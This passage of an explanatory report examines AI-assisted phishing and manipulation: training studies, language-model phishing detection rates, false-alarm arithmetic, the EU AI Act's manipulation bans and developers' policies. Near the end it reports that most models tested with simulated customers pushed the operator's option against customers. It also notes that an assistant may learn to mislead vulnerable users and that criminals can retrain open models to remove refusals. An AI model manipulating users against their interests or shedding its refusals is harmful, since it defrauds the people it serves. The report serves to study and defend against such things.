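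Compulsory training may work better than a page people can close, but this study can't establish that because it had no untrained group. The emails also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mixture could produce a similar decline. About 70% of those who fell for one email never fell for another, which the researchers treat as a benefit of the course, but this could easily happen without any learning. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of failing each of ten tests, the average failure rate in the study, about 78% of the people who failed at all would fail exactly once.

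The new employees' results are better evidence of learning. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. They had less practice with the simulations, though they also knew less about what a normal email from the company looked like.

The strongest randomized evidence for training concerns scams in general. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) assigned 3,000 people in India to play a 15-minute game about scammers' tactics, to watch awareness videos and read safety tips, or to play an unrelated game. The scam game taught players to recognize tactics such as false authority, time pressure and small requests that lead to larger ones. Its players became better than either of the other groups at identifying scams in interactive scenarios, and the improvement remained 21 days later. Both kinds of training at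 first made people more suspicious of genuine offers, but this had worn off by the later test.

The players knew they were judging possible scams, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would recognize one while busy with something else. At UC San Diego Health, people had to notice the phishing email during their ordinary work, which may partly explain why training had so much less effect there.

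Tests of personalized training are still too small to show whether it works better than standard training. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) combined AI-assisted phishing detection with training adapted to the learner. Quiz accuracy improved by 20% to 25%, more than with a commercial course. However, only 18 people received the adapted training, and the study measured quiz answers rather than behavior.

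### Why looking for bad writing fails

Training often relies on clues that AI can easily remove. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants learned nine signs of phishing, including grammatical errors, generic greetings and a lack of personalization. Yet the researchers had deliberately written realistic workplace emails with few language errors.

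A rule about bad grammar does more than miss well-written attacks. It can also make them look safer. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an email is phishing, and that 60% of phishing emails but only 5% of genuine ones contain errors (invented figures). If the email has no errors, the reader should lower the estimate to about 10%:

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

If attackers use AI and only 5% of phishing emails contain errors, correct grammar no longer helps a reader judge the sender, and the estimate should stay at 20%. A reader who still follows the old rule will think the risk has halved. Personalization can mislead in the same way, because someone who has learned that phishing emails are generic may take a mention of a current project as proof that the sender is real.

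Rozema and Davis rated their emails by visible errors and by how well they fitted the workplace. As expected, people clicked on fewer of the emails with many errors and a poor fit (7%) than of those with few errors and a good fit (15%).

Clues about the request itself are harder for a language model to remove. In Francia and colleagues' survey of US workers, 76% of comments about what an email asked for were negative, often because the request involved a password or didn't match how the person's office worked. Urgency was a poor guide, since 43 comments gave it as a reason to believe the email and 39 as a reason to doubt it. The researchers recommend teaching people that personal details don't prove an email is genuine, and that they should check requests through a website or contact they already know.

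Reporting suspicious emails may protect an organization even when some people keep clicking on them. In 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group that Rozema and Davis examined, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked on it. A security team that acts quickly could then remove it from other inboxes. Training did not significantly improve reporting either.

### How well AI detects phishing

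Software can check every email, and it doesn't get tired or busy. In the second half of their phishing study, Heiding and colleagues asked two language models from 2024 to rate how suspicious 381 emails were, and counted a score of 50% or more as an alarm.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, sent in the phishing experiment | 51 | 100% | 15% |
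| AI-written, for invented recipients | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Ordinary phishing from online databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Phishing written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |

Claude detected 97.25% of the phishing emails without a false alarm, while GPT-4o detected about a quarter. Claude missed ten emails, all ordinary phishing, and caught all the tailored emails that had fooled over half of their recipients. An email that convinces people therefore isn't necessarily hard for software to detect.

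These results probably overstate how well Claude would work on a real inbox. The AI-written emails all came from the same tool and set of instructions, so they vary less than 301 emails from different criminals would. Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, and that clue disappears if an attacker takes over a colleague's account. The biggest problem is that the test included only 18 legitimate emails. Claude raised no false alarms on them, but its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%.

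Even a much lower rate can cause trouble, because genuine emails vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose 1 email in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious emails but also flags 1% of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 emails:

- 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 95 of them
- 99,900 are genuine, and the detector flags 999 of them

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged emails, or about 9%, are malicious. Employees who find that ten out of eleven warnings are wrong may well start to ignore them. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low requires testing roughly 3,000 genuine emails in a row without a false alarm.

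The same detector is far more useful on emails where fraud is common. If 1 in 20 emails asking to change a supplier's bank details were fraudulent, about 83% of its warnings would be correct. A company could respond by requiring a phone call instead of deleting the email, so a false alarm would waste a few minutes but wouldn't lose a legitimate message.

### Scam conversations and calls

A romance scammer may spend weeks sending friendly messages before asking for money, and until then the messages may contain nothing for a detector to flag. Gressel and colleagues ran popular safety filters on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters detected none of them.

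Checking every message also multiplies false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, a genuine conversation of 40 messages has a 33% chance of setting it off at least once:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

Software that reads the whole conversation can wait for stronger evidence, such as a new friend recommending an investment. Waiting is less risky than with a phishing email, because a warning is still in time if it arrives before the first payment. A telephone scam leaves only minutes to warn the victim, so Google's Scam Detection feature, available on some Pixel phones since 2025, analyzes the call as it happens and warns the owner before it ends. It runs on the phone, so it does not send private conversations to a company.

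### Tactics or effects

A detector could look for manipulative tactics in the text or for signs of the text's effect on people. Dalmiere, Auriol and colleagues (2025) tried the first approach in *In-context learning for the classification of manipulation techniques in phishing emails*. They gave GPT-4o-mini definitions and examples of 40 tactics and had it search for each one in 100 French phishing emails. Its average accuracy was 76% on the tactics that occurred often enough to measure.

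The results differed greatly between tactics. Of 43 emails the model labeled as flattering, 37 were. It labeled 27 as appeals to authority, but only 5 were, and it found only one of ten attempts to make the reader feel guilty. A single expert had checked labels first produced by the model, which may have inflated the agreement. The test also contained no genuine emails. Real managers use authority and deadlines too, so a model could detect these tactics perfectly and still be poor at detecting fraud.

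Tactics are an even weaker guide to how much a message changes people. In the PUPPET study, scores for manipulative language barely correlated with how far beliefs moved. The wrong explanations that participants trusted most were neutral in tone and cited evidence, so a detector of tactics would not flag them.

Looking for effects is limited in a different way because nobody can observe the effect of one conversation on one person. But a company or an auditor can measure an assistant's average effect in a randomized experiment. The experiment with investment funds found a large effect this way, without classifying any sentences.

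The right approach therefore depends on what needs protecting. An assistant that millions of people use should be tested for its effects before release. For a single email or call, it is probably most useful to detect a dangerous request, such as one for a login code or a transfer to a new account, because a fraudster can drop the flattery and the deadline but still has to ask for the money. Detectors that look for replies that turn a customer's stated worry into a sales argument fall between these two cases, and they work well enough to pick out conversations for human review.

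### What warnings change

Warnings about what to do work better than warnings about the source. In the ViKing experiment, stronger instructions about confidentiality more than halved disclosures, but people who recognized that the caller was an AI often gave away the information anyway.

Disclosing the purpose of a message hasn't helped much either. Warnings did not remove the advantage of tailored advertisements, and investors followed a chatbot's advice just as readily after learning that a bank might profit from it. One explanation is that the warning gave investors a reason to doubt the advice but didn't make it easier to work out which fund was cheaper.

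A reminder may be enough to produce the modest benefit of phishing training. Ho and colleagues describe a follow-up to the 2021 study. Training slightly reduced later clicks, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing another test worked just as well.

Stronger warnings could also make people reject good advice. In the fund experiment, about 64% of participants chose the better fund without advice, 87% with honest advice and 34% with misleading advice. If a share s of chatbots were misleading, people who used one at random would choose correctly at a rate of:

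0.87 × (1 − s) + 0.34 × s

This falls below 64% only if more than about 43% of chatbots are misleading. If fewer are, a warning that made everyone ignore chatbots would leave investors worse off on average. A tool that compared the two funds' total costs would help investors whether or not the chatbot was honest.

### What the EU bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited two kinds of manipulation. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the system materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second covers systems that distort behavior in a similarly harmful way by exploiting a vulnerability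 due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

Both bans apply if distortion is either the system's objective or its effect. They can therefore cover an assistant that learns to mislead vulnerable users during training, even if nobody ordered it to. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission explains that lawful persuasion is not prohibited. Its example of a prohibited system is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative, leading to scams.

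National authorities enforce the bans. Since August 2025, they have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

The requirement of significant harm leaves a large gap. An airline assistant that talks a customer with little money into a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund exploits an economic situation, but a regulator might not consider a loss of $270 significant. The list of vulnerabilities is also narrower than what a customer might reveal. Lack of money fits it well, but ordinary anxiety or having nobody to ask may not. The ban on manipulative techniques could still apply in those cases.

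### How developers treat manipulation

The leading developers address manipulation in different parts of their rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. The framework defines a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

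OpenAI, by contrast, listed persuasion as a risk category in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023 but removed it in April 2025. The company now deals with persuasion through rules on how models behave and how customers may use them. Its October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services to scam or manipulate people or to exploit their vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research, but not for persuasion. The company bans phishing and fraud in its usage policy. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 also tells them not to manipulate users against their own interests, even if a business that has deployed them instructs them to.

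A threshold for exceptional persuasive ability could miss much of the danger. The telephone scam study found that cheap automation was a bigger problem than superhuman persuasion, and an assistant can recommend the wrong fund without being exceptionally persuasive. Rules about behavior address such cases more directly, and they can work. In the tests with simulated customers, one model almost never pushed the operator's option. But nearly all the others pushed it, so a company that wants an assistant to do this can choose another model.

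Phishing is harder for a model to refuse than slanted advice. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. A model that refused to write friendly emails to strangers about their work would also turn away honest customers. The developer can instead check accounts for suspicious patterns, such as requests for hundreds of profiles of strangers followed by hundreds of emails, and close the accounts that show them.

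This monitoring doesn't cover open models that criminals run on their own computers. The phishing software in the German university experiment ran on such models, so no AI company would have seen its requests. Anyone with such a model can also train it further to remove its refusals. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover the bans in Article 5, but fraudsters are already breaking older laws and have to be found before any of these laws can be enforced. Email providers, telephone companies and banks are in a better position to act, because fraudsters still have to get a message to the victim and money out of an account.
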